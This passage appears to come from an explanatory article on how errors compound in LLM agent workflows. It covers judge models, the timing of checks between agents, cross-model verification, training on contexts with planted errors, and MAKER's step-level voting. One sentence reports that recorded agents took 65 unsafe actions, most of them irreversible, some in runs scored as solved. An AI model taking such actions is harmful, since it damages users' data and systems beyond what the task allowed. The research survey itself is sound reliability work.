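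A test that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the record avoids the judge's problem. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 percent of cases but solved the task 72 percent of the time. Agents doing command-line work usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test or an error report exposes a software agent's mistake and a passing test confirms the repair. They describe the comparison as preliminary, and the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. The tests also have to come from outside the agent, since an agent's own tests were little help in the FEATUREARC experiment.

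Judges can also improve with training. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on runs with every step labeled correct or incorrect. In the final stage of training, Scout's reward on a failed run depended mainly on the share of correct steps it left alone multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught. Scout couldn't earn this part of the reward by approving every step or flagging every step, because either would make the product zero.

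Scout was then used to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the attempts it chose succeeded 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 81.8 percent for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, the success rate was 84.3 percent. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so Scout's gain over a single attempt is seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, Scout reached 78.0 percent, just above the 76.8 percent for a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

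Choosing among finished runs works only if each run has its own copy of the environment. An agent can't pay the same ten invoices five times and keep the best attempt, and discarding a run doesn't restore a file the agent deleted during it. Rahman and colleagues also found 65 unsafe actions in their recordings, three quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that counted as solved.

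### Checking before other work builds on the error

A wrong figure is easiest to catch before the agent turns it into prose. Anyone can compare an entry of 1,450 with the invoice it came from. But once the agent has used that figure to write that spending fell slightly in March, a checker has to work out which numbers the sentence is based on before comparing anything.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how much harder errors become to detect as they move through a pipeline of four agents that analyse company finances. They inserted 346 false facts at the first stage and tracked them as they turned into calculations, then prose, then conclusions approved by an editing agent. GPT-4o detected 72.0 percent of the errors at the first stage and 50.9 percent at the last. The strongest model they tested, a large Qwen3.5, detected 87.0 percent at the first stage, and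 they project that it would detect only 60 to 65 percent at the last.

Singh and Pawar describe error propagation with a model much like THERP's, in which an error's chance of escaping depends only on its current form. At the first handoff between agents, 24.6 percent of errors escape, compared with 48.3 percent at the second and 89.3 percent at the third. They therefore recommend putting most of the checking effort into the first handoff.

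When tools checked the work at every handoff, 16.2 percent of the errors survived, compared with 58.4 percent when the same tools checked only the finished report. The second figure is just 2.3 points lower than with no check at all. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the comparison also changes the number of checks, and several checks would catch more errors than one even if timing made no difference. The design also favours early checks because every false fact entered at the first stage. A check at the first handoff can't catch a mistake that the third agent makes while writing the prose.

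*Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (2025) moves the check earlier still. Its system, SeqCV, works through the parts of a task in order and stops to check each short stretch of text. It keeps the text only if several different language models consistently support what it asserts. Otherwise, it discards the text and splits that part of the task into smaller ones. Later parts build only on text that has passed, so they are unlikely to inherit an error. The paper reports that, in the best case, accuracy was 30 percent higher than that of existing agent systems.

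Agreement between models is weaker evidence than a test, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and will all support any misconception they share. Using different models still protects against errors specific to one model or one unlucky sample.

### Training on records that contain errors

Developers can also change how the model responds to the record without changing the record itself. The aim is to stop wrong text in the context from lowering the model's accuracy, which is a narrower goal than that of training for self-correction.

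Nam and colleagues trained three small models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, with synthetic wrong answers already in the conversation. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. Compared with the same training without the planted errors, accuracy was 43 percent higher when the test conversation contained the model's own wrong replies and 60 percent higher when the user had suggested the wrong answer. These are relative gains averaged over models and tests.

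The averages combine very different results across models and tests. With three wrong replies in context, the training raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on a set of GPQA questions from 4.0 to 33.8 percent. Qwen3-4B, the most accurate of the three models, gained nothing on average on the reasoning tests but about 18 points on tests of social understanding.

Gemma's result suggests that part of the gain may come simply from learning to reject the displayed answer. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent, and a score of 4 percent means that the model nearly always chose the planted answer or another wrong one. Rejecting the planted answer and guessing among the other three would be right a third of the time, which is almost exactly what the trained model achieved. The model may therefore have learned little more than that the displayed answer is wrong. This would make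 an agent less reliable, because its earlier answers are mostly right.

Nam and colleagues also acknowledge that the training did not reliably help models making repeated live attempts at a problem. In that situation the earlier mistakes are the model's own, often on a problem it couldn't solve in the first place, and ignoring them only restores its original ability.

Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 40,000 problems paired with a wrong draft and 40,000 paired with a right one, so that the model would not learn to distrust all earlier work. For each wrong draft, they joined a check that correctly rejects the draft to a solution produced without seeing the draft, both written by the model itself. This taught the model to start afresh after a rejection. For right drafts, the examples ended by reusing the draft's answer.

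On the AIME 2024 problems, training raised accuracy with a wrong draft in view from 17.5 to 40.6 percent. Accuracy from a clean start was 51.9 percent before training. If that rate stayed the same, *a* fell from 0.66 to 0.22. Accuracy on the other three maths contests improved by only 2 to 7 points. Because AIME 2024 supplied 10 of the 60 problems, the average gain per problem was about 8 points, and most of the contextual drag remained.

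The trained model also did notably worse when the draft was right, even though half of its training examples showed how to reuse a correct draft. Cheng and colleagues see this as a trade-off between resisting bad context and using good context. The invoice agent's notes are right far more often than wrong, so a small loss on good notes could cancel a large gain on bad ones.

### Small steps, with a vote on each

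All of these remedies repair a setup in which one model reads a growing record of its own work. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) removed that record in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They tested their approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 - 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

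Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the language model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. Because the prompt leaves out earlier reasoning and the list of past moves, the model can't continue a pattern of mistakes in them or try to justify an earlier argument.

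The position itself can still carry an error forward. If one call returns a wrong position, the next will work faithfully from it, just as the invoice agent works from 2,250. MAKER guards against this by voting. The software samples answers to the same step until one answer leads every other by k votes. (This k is a number of votes, not the basic error probability.) Let p be the chance that a single sample is right, and suppose that all the wrong samples agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

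1 / (1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, whose error rate was around one in 1,000 per move. At that rate, the system would have practically no chance of completing the whole puzzle correctly without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one decision in a million, which gives the system about a 35 percent chance of finishing without an error. A lead of three reduces it to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9 percent. The team used a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

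Most steps need only three samples, so the extra reliability from voting takes roughly three times the computation. At this error rate, a lead of four votes would be enough for a billion steps. Small steps keep the computation low. If each call had to produce many moves, votes would agree only when whole sequences matched, and the expected computation grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

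The calculation assumes that the samples err independently, meaning that *a* is zero between one vote and the next. This assumption was nearly true. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never failed on the same move. But in the full puzzle, move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle, because some of the samples read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. These errors came from a shared input that was easy to misread, as a blurred scan would be, and not from anything in an earlier step.

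Voting makes such a case worse if the misreading is common enough. Suppose only 40 percent of samples are right and the others agree on one wrong answer. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins 23 percent of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces that to 2 percent.

To reduce shared errors, MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and samples again. Long answers usually contained confused, repetitive reasoning, and about one in ten was wrong. They were too rare to affect the overall error rate much. But without this filter, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than if errors had been independent. Discarding suspect answers removed some of these joint errors.

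Sinha and colleagues found that voting only marginally improved Gemma 3 12B's performance on the running sum. Every sample was based on the same growing record, including any mistakes in it, and the model answered without writing out its working. Voting doesn't help if an old error or a sum that is too hard pushes every sample toward the same wrong total. It helped much more in MAKER, probably because each vote came from a short, clean prompt and a model that wrote out its reasoning.

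The design requires a task that someone already knows how to divide into steps. All the relevant information from earlier steps must fit into a short description that can be passed to the next one. Software must be able to check whether two answers to a step match exactly, and the model must be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one. In early trials, they also let agents divide up the work, and the agents did well at multiplying five- and six-digit numbers.

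Adding up the ten invoices meets the conditions if the scans are clear. Each call would receive one invoice and the total so far, and return a new total. Finding out why the payment doesn't match is harder to fit into this form, because the agent can't know beforehand which documents it will need, and two sound investigations may take steps in different orders. Fixing a software bug raises the same difficulty, since two correct repairs seldom match word for word. For these tasks, developers have to let the agent keep more of its record, and they rely on outside tests and early checks to catch the errors in it.
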